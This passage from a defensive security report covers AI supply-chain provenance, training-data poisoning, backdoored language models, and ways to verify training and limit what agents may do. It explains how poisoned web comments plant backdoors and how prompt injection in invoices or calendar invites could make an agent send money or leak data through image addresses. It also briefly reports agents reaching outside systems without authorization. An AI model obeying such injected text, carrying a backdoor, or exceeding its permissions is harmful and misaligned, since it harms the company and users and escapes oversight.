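The estimate is rough because the researchers used only one set of filters and, to avoid harming real websites, replaced comments in saved copies of pages. Their comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 such short comments would plant the same backdoor.

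Still, the test shows that a source's name can reveal little about who poisoned the data. A record of the exact page identifies the website, but the website's owner may be innocent and the commenter anonymous. The risk of being identified can deter an employee but is unlikely to deter a stranger with a throwaway account.

### Which models are affected?

Provenance is more useful after someone has discovered the poisoning than before. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model later. The defender has this advantage only if the exact data, or at least a hash of every document, still exists.

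LAION-5B contained abuse images, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the image generators that descended from it. No set of records connected the dataset to the models trained on it and then to the models other people made from those.

For web data, the record also has to be detailed enough to identify individual pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in the open training collection Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. If investigators found 250 bad pages in Common Crawl and the records named only the archive, a search would return a large share of the world's language models. Many of those models would not have been trained on the bad pages, because each developer selects and filters pages differently. A developer that kept a hash of every page as it was crawled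 and recorded which pages passed the filters could check its own models in minutes, though an affected model might still need retraining.

### Can a buyer refuse unknown sources?

A hospital that downloads an image model can refuse every supplier it doesn't know. This would be a good defence against BadBone, provided the known suppliers are honest and have secured their own systems. The X-ray company can likewise accept scans only from hospitals under contract.

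A developer of large language models cannot refuse data from unknown authors without giving up most of the web. Wikipedia has moderators and a history of every edit, but it supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker can also get around those safeguards by making an edit just before a snapshot is taken.

Developers could instead be selective about which web text they use. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or filtering them more strictly than the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive crawls to find text that visitors have added. These measures need more detailed provenance than a list of web addresses, because developers have to know which parts of a page the site's owner wrote.

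The false-comfort objection is therefore largely right about large models trained on the open web, at least when their records only name a crawl. It is much weaker for downloaded models and for small datasets from known suppliers. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. But since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them.

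### How often do such attacks happen?

Attackers have had more success with ordinary software than with poisoned data. Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that most active incidents involve developers' working practices and public package repositories. In a campaign called Phantom Raven, attackers registered package names that AI coding assistants had invented, then waited for developers or their agents to install the packages. Lee says that manipulated weights still appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations.

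He gives no figures, and his company has products to sell, but the public cases fit his account. The LiteLLM attack used a software package, and the hundred malicious models on Hugging Face carried hostile code, not backdoored weights. PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone against a deployed system.

Other reports use "poisoning" more loosely. ITPro describes a Microsoft study that found 50 examples of "AI recommendation poisoning" from 31 companies in 60 days. The companies hid instructions in buttons that ask an AI assistant to summarise a page, so that the assistant would remember and favour their brands. This did not involve training data. The study does show that ordinary businesses have a motive to plant brand preferences in models, as Graf and colleagues did, since those preferences would serve the same purpose.

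The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that backdoors are absent than it would be for malicious packages. A package that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, and security companies look for that traffic. A backdoored model may do nothing unusual for years. Suppose 20 models in wide use had backdoors and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery. The chance that all 20 would go undiscovered is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

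There are also good reasons to think such attacks are rare. An attacker who poisons a large model has to wait months for results, and can't be sure that the documents will get into the training data or that the backdoor will survive post-training. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data the main obstacle, more than producing enough of them. A thief who wants credentials can get them faster with a malicious package.

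A company with a limited security budget should therefore secure its software packages first. But it should start recording its training data at the same time, because it can't reliably reconstruct those records after somebody finds a backdoor.

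## Verifying training claims without trusting the developer

Suppose the X-ray company fine-tunes its model on scans that patients never agreed to share. Because it owns the training platform, it can leave those scans out of the record and still produce valid signatures. SLSA's requirements for the builder do not prevent this. A neutral platform such as AIBoMGen would require the company to hand over its data.

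Researchers have developed three other ways to check such a record.

| Method | What it can show | Whom the buyer still has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | A known program ran on genuine hardware and reported certain inputs and outputs | The chip makers and whoever reviewed the program | Special processors and some loss of speed |
| Transcript check | The saved checkpoints fit the declared data, apart from small additions | An auditor who sees the data, code and weights | 1.3 per cent of the training computation in the published test, plus any retraining |
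| Zero-knowledge proof | Every update followed the declared procedure and used only examples from a fixed dataset | The designers of the proof system and its software | About 17 seconds per training step in the published test, for a small add-on to a model |

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), this isolation is meant to hold even against the operating system and the hardware's owner. This suits the X-ray company's case, because whoever might cheat may also own the machine. On current servers, the protected part is often a whole virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never has.

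A buyer could use such a machine to check a training run as follows:

1. The company publishes its training program. Anyone can compute a hash of the program and the system around it, which engineers call the measurement.
2. When the protected machine starts, the processor measures the software that it actually loads.
3. The program hashes the base model and each dataset as it reads them, trains the model and hashes the result. It passes a digest of this list to the processor.
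4. The processor signs a short statement, called a quote, that contains the measurement and the digest. The manufacturer has certified the signing key.
5. The buyer checks the certificate, compares the measurement with the expected one, and compares the digest with the published list and the model file.

The hardware measures the software at launch but not the data that the software reads later. If the program trains on two folders of scans but hashes only one, the attestation quote is still genuine, but the list of training data is incomplete. Someone therefore has to read the program's code before its measurement can support a claim about the training data. AICert, a system described by Vandendriessche and colleagues, limits this work by supporting fine-tuning only inside one predefined container. It ties the settings, dataset hashes and finished weights to measurements that a security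 chip takes as the machine boots.

Large models also need protected GPUs, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023 with its Hopper generation. A protected GPU runs only authenticated firmware and can prove its identity, so the buyer checks two documents, for example a quote from an Intel processor and a report from the NVIDIA chip. On the newer Blackwell generation, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after these checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

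The protection still has gaps when many GPUs work together, as they do in any large training run. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Hopper H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor but leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unprotected. H100s that work together have to communicate through the host to stay secure. Blackwell chips encrypt both the memory and the links.

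On Blackwell B300 systems, software on the host manages the network that connects the GPUs, and several customers can share that network. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer could verify the processor, the GPUs' protected mode and the apparent health of the network, but could not yet get signed evidence about the managing software or the routing tables. The customer has to trust whoever runs the host for those parts, which is a problem if the host belongs to the developer whose claims are being checked.

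The slowdown for training is hard to estimate. *The Serialized Bridge* summarises earlier studies of Hopper GPUs, in which protected models answered requests at close to normal speed when the work was mostly arithmetic, but slowed down more when it involved moving data. Training across many GPUs moves a great deal of data, so those results may not apply to it.

### Broken hardware and wrong inputs

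An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can sign a quote for a program that never ran, and the buyer cannot tell it from a real one. Vandendriessche and colleagues point to a history of side-channel flaws in SGX and TDX, two Intel technologies that produce such quotes. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, so a buyer should also reject quotes from machines with out-of-date firmware.

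The X-ray company would be a difficult opponent because it could experiment on its own machine for months. If the company rented the machine from a cloud provider instead, the risk would be lower because it would have no physical access to the machine. But the buyer would then have to trust the cloud provider not to help the company cheat.

The company can supply the wrong data without breaking the system's security. If it puts the forbidden scans in a folder named "hospital A", the program hashes the folder, trains on it and reports the correct digest. The buyer can detect this only if they know what the digest should be. If hospital A has signed the digest of the scans it supplied, the company's digest will not match. This improves on a record that the company writes itself, because the company can no longer train on the forbidden scans and omit them from the record.

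### Checking a training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a check that needs no special hardware. They introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor that certain data produced certain weights. The idea grew out of proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme in which a developer supports a claim to own a model by showing how it was trained.

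The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues therefore combined several tests that need less computing power.

In the most reliable test, the auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and trains on the data that the developer declared for that stretch. The result will not match the later checkpoint exactly, because of rounding, but it should be close. The test measures

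error = (distance between the rerun and the reported checkpoint) ÷ (average distance that the two moved from the start).

If the reported checkpoint is 10 units from the start, the rerun is 10.2 units from the start, and the two are 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.5 divided by the average distance of 10.1, or about 5 per cent. The auditor compares this with the error between honest reruns of the same stretch of training.

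Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the other tests only run the saved models, called checkpoints, on examples. These tests rely on Choi and colleagues' finding that a language model remembers an example best just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. To score how well a model remembers an example, the auditor takes its average loss (its prediction error) on text it has never seen and subtracts its loss on the example. If the developer declares that the model was trained on a batch of documents between checkpoints 8 and 9, the score for those documents should jump at checkpoint 9. If it doesn't, the checkpoint probably did not come from that data.

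The same scores give an upper limit on the share of declared examples that the developer skipped. The cutoff is the jump size that 10 per cent of unseen examples fall below. Examples the model trained on should rarely fall below it. If 2 per cent of the declared examples do, at most about 20 per cent of them (2 ÷ 10) can have been missing from training.

### Fixing the order of the data

A forger could pass these tests by actually carrying out a different training run that ends at the same weights. For example, the forger could start that run from weights very close to the final ones, or design training examples that push the weights towards them.

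Choi and colleagues block both tricks by using a hash, rather than the developer's choice, to determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The developer produces this hash by hashing every example, joining the results with a short random number, and hashing them again. Changing one bit of one example completely changes the starting weights and the order, so a forger cannot adjust the data to suit the weights while keeping either fixed. The auditor can work out the correct order from the hashes alone and test whether the checkpoints fit it.

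### Which forgeries the tests catch

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints.

| Forgery | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data after the join |
| Inventing checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no sign of remembering their data |
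| Declaring data that the model never saw | Too many declared examples with a small jump in memory |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining then confirms |

Undeclared data, the X-ray company's offence, is the hardest to find. The memory tests cannot detect it because the auditor lacks the extra examples and so cannot measure whether the model remembers them. In the experiments, the extra data stood out when Choi and colleagues concentrated it in one stretch of training, whether they added 50 per cent more of the same kind of text or 5 per cent more data as computer code.

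If the developer instead spreads undeclared data over the run, the auditor has to retrain randomly chosen stretches. Suppose 9 of the 18 stretches contain undeclared data. Retraining three stretches has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of those nine, and takes one-sixth of the original run's compute. The headline figure of 1.3 per cent excludes retraining.

A small amount of undeclared data would probably escape detection. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 2025 poisoning study contained about 420,000 tokens, and a single batch in the GPT-2 run contained 491,520. A developer could therefore hide all 250 documents in one of the run's 18,000 training steps. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet find inserted backdoors or copyright violations, and they describe the tests as a first proposal that others should try to break.

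It is also unclear how well the method works at larger scales. The largest model in the main experiments was Pythia, with one billion parameters. The memory effect grew clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened near the end of training. The method also cannot be used for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during the run and nobody can fix the order in advance. Developers of today's leading models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a transcript check would miss an important part of their training.

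The auditor also has to see the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which would limit leaks but bring back some of the need for trust that the method was meant to remove. Akgül and colleagues write that newer versions of proof-of-learning account for a developer's incentive to cheat but still don't verify the arithmetic.

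### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The developer turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and the proof convinces anyone who checks it that the developer knows values that satisfy them all. The X-ray company could in principle prove how it fine-tuned its model while keeping the scans secret.

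Proving every operation in a large model's training would take an enormous amount of computation. In October 2025, Akgül and colleagues proposed a system for a less demanding case, LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. For a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA adds two narrow matrices whose product adjusts the layer. At rank 8, each added matrix is eight numbers wide on its narrow side, so the two contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

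Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, a Merkle commitment to the dataset and a hash of the training settings. Ideally an outside notary stores these values so the developer cannot change them later. Each record in the dataset includes its source, licence and cleaning method.

The developer can then choose examples for each training step in two ways. With a public seed, anyone can work out which records belong to which step, so the developer cannot skip inconvenient records unnoticed. In private mode, the positions stay hidden, and the developer proves only that each example belongs to the committed dataset. Hiding the positions added 6.4 per cent to the proving time.

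For every training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the dataset, and that it computed the correction to the adapter properly and applied it with the declared settings. The proof includes a hash of the model before and after the step. Each step must start from the hash where the last one ended, so the hashes won't match if a step is missing or has been added.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round. With 14 binary digits after the binary point, the program multiplies a weight of 0.37 by 16,384 and stores 6,062, which represents about 0.369995. The system also replaces some functions with approximations. These changes made the models slightly worse at predicting text, and perplexity rose by 2.2 per cent at rank 8 and 2.9 per cent at rank 16.

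Finally, the system combines the proofs in pairs until only one is left. Akgül and colleagues report these sizes and checking times on a laptop.

| Proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 220 kB | 7.6 milliseconds |
| 10,000 steps | 2.6 MB | 132 milliseconds |
| Whole run | 4.1 MB | 181 milliseconds |

Producing the proofs takes much longer. On a GPU server, proving each step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 proofs made one after another would take almost 47 hours. Doubling the sequence length more than doubled the time per step.

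### How far this is from a frontier model

Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned or give its size, so nobody can say exactly how far it was from a leading one, but the amount of training can be roughly compared. If each proof covers a full batch of 64 sequences, 10,000 steps process at most 1.3 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study, itself small by current standards, trained on 260 billion. At 16.8 seconds a step, proofs for 260 billion tokens would take more than a year on one server. That figure is based on updating only an adapter, and proofs for updating all the weights would take far longer. More servers could share the work, but Akgül and colleagues call proofs of full fine-tuning expensive and do not claim that they are ready for production.

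Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The models trained for one pass over the main dataset of 200,000 examples. At 64 examples a step, that would take about 3,100 steps, but the results describe a single pass of 10,000 steps. The limits the system enforced on each category of data add up to only 15,600 examples per pass. These could be errors in the description, but they are a reason to wait for an independent test before accepting the claim that verifiable fine-tuning is "feasible today".

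If the method works as described, it closes a gap left by transcript checks. The developer cannot add even one undeclared document to the fine-tuning, because the proof for that step would fail. An illustrator could therefore get convincing evidence that her original file was not used in fine-tuning. The evidence would not cover the starting model, which the proof identifies only by its hash and which may already have been trained on her drawing.

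### Benchmark scores from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can also produce a benchmark score. The evaluator supplies a test program and questions, and the developer supplies the weights. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and passes the score to the processor, which signs it together with both hashes. Neither side has to reveal the weights or the questions to the other, as long as both have checked the program. A research system called Laminator uses this method to issue signed "property cards" that describe how a model was trained and how it behaves.

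An attested score prevents the developer from inventing a number or testing one model and releasing another, but the developer can still run the test many times and publish only the best result. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and each run draws 500 questions at random from a large pool. The best of ten runs would average about 73 per cent, and its attestation would be genuine. Requiring every run to appear in a public log before anyone sees its score would help.

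The developer could also have trained the model on the test questions. To rule this out, the buyer would need evidence about the training as well as the score. Even then, comparing the questions with the training text would reveal only those that matched it closely enough.

### An expired proposal for a full chain

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes linking all the records about a model, from its training data to its individual answers. The document is an individual draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, was the sole author, and the draft was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

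Under the proposal, a developer signs a record of the training data, then records of the weights, any quantized copy and the deployed service. Each record after the first contains a hash of the one before. The service also signs every answer. An auditor who doubts an answer could follow the hashes back to the data, and a customer could notice if the provider had substituted a cheaper model, provided the signing key is tied to the stated weights.

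The draft includes hardware evidence only in the deployment record, so its training claims rely on the developer's word. Its example data record has fields stating that all the data is licensed and that screening for poisoned data flagged no documents. Sharif lists false claims about training data among the threats to address, but a dishonest developer can sign both fields as easily as an honest one. The chain may deter some developers from lying, because it would permanently record the false claim and who made it.

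The record of a quantized copy is stronger because it includes the hash of the original weights and the error in each layer. But Liu and Tsai point out that the record does not have to include the calibration file, which a verifier needs to repeat the calculation, and that a small targeted change can stay within the permitted errors.

A second Internet-Draft, Messous (2026), *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines standard fields for attesting a model's weights and the provenance of its training data. The draft is likewise a proposal, and its author works for Huawei.

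### Honest training on bad data

Suppose the laboratory with 250 poisoned pages among its billion uses every method at once. Its model would pass every check and still have the backdoor. The protected hardware would report a digest that covers all billion pages, including the poisoned ones. An auditor who reran several stretches of training would get nearly the same weights. Memorization tests would give the expected result for the poisoned pages, because the model did train on them. A zero-knowledge proof, if the laboratory could produce one, would confirm that every step followed the declared procedure.

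Rebuilding a faithful quantization of a malicious model likewise does not reveal the attack, and Liu and Tsai add that attesting the calculation in hardware would not reveal it either.

A laboratory could put a filter for suspicious documents inside the attested program. A buyer would then know that the filter ran on every document, but the filter would still miss the same documents as it would anywhere else. Akgül and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It can prove that a model trained on no more than 600 examples labelled "medical", but if the developer labels a patient's record "general", the proof counts it as general.

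## Why provenance is kept apart from control over what an agent may do

A company could verify every step in the making of a language model and still give that model too much power. The danger is greatest when the model runs an agent, a system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that send email, search files or make purchases. Those tasks arise only after the laboratory has finished the model, and whoever deploys the agent decides which tools it gets and whose instructions it should follow.

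Signatures and provenance are design-time measures, which people apply while they build, train or select a system. A runtime authority control limits what an agent may do while it is working, which resources it may use and on whose behalf it may act.

### The argument

The case for keeping the two apart has four steps:

1. A model's provenance consists of facts that were settled before anyone used the model, such as its digest, its training data and the platform that trained it.
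2. Whether an agent may take a particular action depends on who asked for it, for what purpose, which resources it affects and what has happened in the meantime. Most of these facts did not exist when the laboratory trained the model.
3. Complete provenance therefore can't settle whether the action is authorized.
4. Authorization can't settle provenance either, because an administrator can give the same permissions to a model from any source.

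Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that people who deploy agents increasingly face three questions: which tools an agent should have for a task, which data it may process, and whether the combination stays within the assigned task. A laboratory that trains one model for thousands of customers can't answer any of these questions in advance.

Even a perfectly trained model would need outside information to tell which requests are authorized, so good evidence about its training is not enough. Suppose that at noon a finance director withdraws an employee's right to approve payments. The employee's request at 11 a.m. was authorized and the same request at 1 p.m. is not, although the model has not changed. The company has to keep a current list of who may do what, and some part of the system has to consult it.

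Current language models do not rigorously separate their instructions from the untrusted text they read, according to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025). This is why prompt injection works, and an agent may use the user's access rights to carry out a command hidden in that text.

### One signed model in two deployments

Suppose a company downloads a signed model with a full training record and uses it for two agents. One can only read an employee's calendar and answer questions about it, while the other pays invoices. The model's digest, signature and provenance are the same in both cases, so every check on its origin gives the same result.

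An outsider now sends the company a calendar invitation and an invoice, each containing a hidden instruction to transfer $400 to the outsider's account. The calendar agent may try to obey, but it has no payment tool. The payments agent could send the money. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of its AI risk map, says the severity of such a "rogue action" is directly proportional to the agent's capabilities.

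The calendar agent can still do some harm. Díaz and colleagues describe how an attacker can trick an agent into putting private data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the application fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker. So a company that wants a safe read-only agent must also control how the application displays the agent's answers.

The same agent can also need different limits for different users. Google Cloud advises developers to consider whether an agent should call a tool under its own identity or the user's. Suppose the calendar agent's own account can open every calendar in the company. If the agent uses that account, an intern could ask for the chief executive's appointments and get them. The calendar system would block the request if the agent used the intern's identity instead. The model's training record can't show which identity the agent uses.

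Now suppose the calendar agent runs a backdoored model instead. The backdoor Hu and colleagues planted would have no effect here, because it works by running a command and the calendar agent can't run commands. But another backdoor could make the agent leave out an appointment or give the wrong time, using only the access the agent needs for its job.

Limits on the payments agent would likewise reduce the damage without removing the backdoor. If the agent may make any payment under $100, a backdoored model could make 20 payments of $99 and send away $1,980. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually authorized steps can add up to a result nobody approved. A daily limit would help, but the company still wouldn't know that its model had a backdoor, and might later trust it with more.

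An uncompromised model can still cause harm. In January 2026, a US government request for comments on agent security, published in the Federal Register (2026), listed harmful behaviour by uncompromised models as a separate risk from poisoned data and deliberate backdoors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents running their own models, whose origin was not in doubt, had reached outside systems without authorization.

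### How Google divides the subject

Google's guidance roughly follows this division. In their 2024 supply-chain paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues say an organisation should be able to tell who created a model in production, which systems trained it, what data went into it, whether it has changed since publication and which evaluations it has been through. Their list does not include which tools the model may call or who may give it instructions. They warn in a footnote that to secure an AI system, developers must protect the application that uses the model as well as the model itself.

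Díaz and colleagues took up the other half in May 2025 with three principles for agents. The table applies them to the payments agent.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human controllers | The system distinguishes its authorized users' instructions from other text, and asks before critical or irreversible actions | The agent takes orders from finance staff, not from the text of an invoice |
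| Limited powers | Permissions fit the agent's purpose and the current request, and the agent cannot extend them | The agent can't make payments while it answers a question about last year's accounts |
| Observable actions | Secure logs record inputs, tool calls and outputs, and ideally the steps of reasoning in between | An auditor can see which invoice led to which payment |

The principle of limited powers extends an old security rule called least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs. Díaz and colleagues think a fixed minimum is too crude for an agent that may write a poem one minute and delete files the next, so they want its permissions to change with the request. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, similarly found that respondents to the US government's request widely agreed that established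 security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

Google enforces such limits with what it calls a policy engine, a program outside the model that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. The engine can allow the call, block it or ask the user to confirm. In one example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and requires confirmation for those between $100 and $500. The limit holds even if an attacker has tricked the model or planted a backdoor in it, because the model's reasoning plays no part in the decision.

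Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to write for agents with many possible actions, and that they often fail to account for context. An agent that reads a document and then emails someone may be sending a summary the user asked for, or it may be leaking secrets. Google therefore adds a second layer of defences that use AI models, including separate "guard models" that check for signs of attack. These defences account for context better but provide no guarantees.

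The second layer also includes adversarial training, in which developers show the model many examples of attacks and teach it to ignore them. This is a design-time measure meant to improve the agent's behaviour at runtime. A provenance record could accurately document that a laboratory did this training, but it could not show that the model will resist the next attack. The line between design time and runtime is therefore only a rough guide, and the difference between where something came from and what it may do is more important.

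In October 2025 Google brought both subjects under one framework. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0, which extended the Secure AI Framework to agents, added a map of agent risks and adopted the three principles. Google also donated the data behind SAIF's risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI. A Google paper on securing AI in companies lists the integrity of models and data under infrastructure controls, and agent permissions, user control and observability under application controls.

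Provenance is kept apart from agent controls partly because different organisations can do the work. Google's *Focus on Agents* assigns all three agent controls to "model consumers", the organisations that build a model into a product, because they choose the tools and know the users.

However, keeping the subjects in separate documents can make provenance problems easier to miss. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions for organisations, covering identity, logging, user control, the model's built-in safeguards, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing. None of them covers where the model came from. A company could answer yes to all seven while running an unsigned model from an unknown uploader, and would have to consult other parts of SAIF to notice the problem.

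### When an attestation counts as evidence

In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (September 2026), Koch works out the relationship in more detail for agents that do engineering work, such as editing code or designing circuit boards. Koch wants a system to decide whether the evidence justifies merging the code, deploying the program or sending the board to a factory before anyone takes that step.

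He accepts a signed SLSA attestation as good evidence of how a piece of software was built. But he argues that neither it nor a bill of materials should automatically count as proof of human authority, or of safety. In his scheme, each source of evidence has a profile that lists the properties it is able to establish, and

trusted properties = properties the evidence claims ∩ properties its source's profile allows.

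The symbol ∩ means that a property must be in both lists. Suppose a company requires three things before it deploys a program: build provenance, passed tests and the release manager's approval. The build platform's attestation establishes the provenance, and a test log establishes that the tests passed. Nothing establishes the approval, so the system blocks the deployment.

Suppose the build platform adds the words "approved by the release manager" to its attestation. The signature is genuine, but the platform's profile does not allow it to establish human authority. In the strict version of Koch's scheme, the system rejects the whole attestation instead of ignoring the extra claim.

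The release manager could sign an approval in the same in-toto format. That approval would also be an attestation, so the format can carry evidence of authority. It would differ from a provenance attestation in who signs it and what the signer is in a position to decide. The system would still need a current record showing that the manager has the right to approve releases.

An approval can also be genuine but out of date. If the manager approves a program at 10:00 and the agent edits it at 10:05, the program's digest no longer matches the one in the approval. Koch therefore wants the system to check again immediately before deployment. It would confirm that the digest and policy match those the manager approved, that the manager still has authority, and that nobody has already used a single-use approval.

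Koch has implemented the rules in research software and tested that they give the intended answers in predefined cases. He does not claim that they reduce errors in real companies. The scheme relies on the services that report who holds authority, and it cannot detect fraud by a manager who is entitled to approve. These limits do not affect his point about attestations, which depends only on the information available to a build platform.

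### Components that arrive while the agent runs

The argument's first step depends on provenance being complete before use. For an agent it often isn't, because the agent may load a new tool, retrieve documents or call another model during a task. *SOK*, a survey of attacks on agents' runtime supply chains, describes a shift in the attack surface from build-time artifacts to dependencies that the agent picks up as it works.

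*Focus on Agents* lists several ways such components can go wrong. A third-party tool may have a misleading description that tricks the agent into using it for something harmful. An attacker may poison the documents from which the agent retrieves facts. Malicious text may enter the agent's memory and influence later, unrelated tasks. A safety classifier that supports the agent is another model, with its own suppliers and flaws.

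*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among ten practitioners from eight companies. A particular concern was connectors based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that links agents to tools and data. Some of the companies block or tightly limit these connectors by default. Participants said that tools able to pull in code or documents from internal systems expand the supply chain in ways that are hard to see. The meeting was small and by invitation, so it doesn't show how common such restrictions are.

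This objection shows that a company can't check provenance once and then turn to permissions. It has to check each component when it arrives, which may be in the middle of a task. But provenance and permission remain separate questions. If the payments agent loads a connector signed by the company's bank, the signature shows that the bank published the connector, not that this employee may pay this supplier. Koch notes that MCP leaves robust authorization to its implementers.

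Lists of agent risks separate the two for the same reason. The top ten risks for agents from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, include supply-chain problems such as poisoned tools loaded at runtime. Palo Alto Networks' summary of the list shows abuse of identity and privileges as a separate entry.

Participants in the summit also suggested treating an agent's actions as supply-chain artifacts, with provenance recorded as the agent works. This makes sense when an agent writes code for other people, who will want to know which model wrote it and from what sources. But a record that an agent changed a file doesn't show that it was allowed to. The participants seem to have recognized this, since they separately proposed that only experienced developers use agents to change code, while junior engineers could use them for read-only tasks.

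Retrieved documents are a harder case. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that agents change basic assumptions about the separation of code from data and about the boundaries of authority. For example, an agent may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction, whereas an ordinary accounting program treats the invoice as data.

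An instruction's authority depends partly on where it came from. "Pay this today" is an order if the finance director types it, but only a request if it appears in a supplier's invoice. The system therefore needs to know the source of each piece of text. It also needs to know what that source is allowed to order, which provenance does not establish. A valid signature can show that an invoice came from a real supplier, but it does not give the agent authority to pay it.

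### Checks during use and permissions based on origin

Another objection is that provenance is itself a runtime control, because software can check a signature each time it loads a model or a tool. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, for example, checks a program's provenance when somebody tries to start it.

The check does happen at runtime, but it concerns something that happened earlier, so "design-time" describes the facts in the record better than it describes the moment when someone reads them. The result does not depend on whether the user is about to ask for a calendar entry or a bank transfer, but it can change for other reasons. If a laboratory discovers on Tuesday that thieves have its signing key, a company should stop accepting signatures that it accepted on Monday. That changes which sources the company trusts, but the agent's permissions may stay the same.

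A stronger objection is that permissions can depend directly on provenance. Binary Authorization already gives a program the identity needed to access users' email only if the program's provenance satisfies the service's policy. For agents, Díaz and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires the user's approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company if it has just read something from a source known to be suspicious.

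In both cases, provenance is an input to a decision about authority. Somebody entitled to set the rules decided what each origin should allow, and another company could decide differently from the same record. A hospital might give a verified model access to patient files while a bank lets the same model draft only marketing text. The objection therefore shows that provenance and control must work together, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing.

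Provenance and control over what an agent may do also protect each other. An attacker who replaced a policy engine or guard model could remove the limits on an agent without touching the agent itself, so a company needs provenance for its controls as well as for its models. Provenance also depends on controls, because a training platform's records are weak evidence if too many people have permission to use its signing key.

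### A policy that uses both

Suppose the company writes these rules for its payments agent, using the purchase limits from Google's example:

- **Origin.** The agent can make payments only if it runs the approved model and a connector signed by the bank.
- **Requester.** The request must come from someone on the current list of finance staff.
- **Amount.** Payments under $100 need no confirmation, those from $100 to $500 do, and the engine blocks anything larger. The agent may pay out at most $1,000 a day.
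- **Recent input.** If the agent has read a document from outside the company during the task, the employee must confirm any payment that the other rules allow.

The table shows how the policy engine would treat six requests, each made before the agent has paid out anything that day.

| Requester | Model and connector | Outside document read | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance employee | Both verified | No | $60 | Paid |
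| Finance employee | Both verified | Yes | $60 | Employee must confirm |
| Finance employee | Both verified | No | $300 | Employee must confirm |
| Finance employee | Both verified | No | $800 | Blocked |
| Finance employee | Connector unsigned | No | $60 | Blocked |
| Sales employee | Both verified | No | $60 | Blocked |

The unsigned connector fails because of its origin, even though the employee was allowed to make the payment. The sales employee's request fails even though the software is exactly what the company approved. When the agent has read an outside document, the engine uses that document's origin to set how much human approval the payment needs.

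The policy has weaknesses. Most invoices come from outside the company, so employees would have to confirm nearly all the agent's real work, and someone who confirms 40 payments a day may stop reading them. The company could exempt suppliers whose bank details it has verified, but it would then have to protect the list of those suppliers from tampering. A verified model with a backdoor could also make ten payments of $99 in a day without breaking a rule, as long as it had read no outside document.

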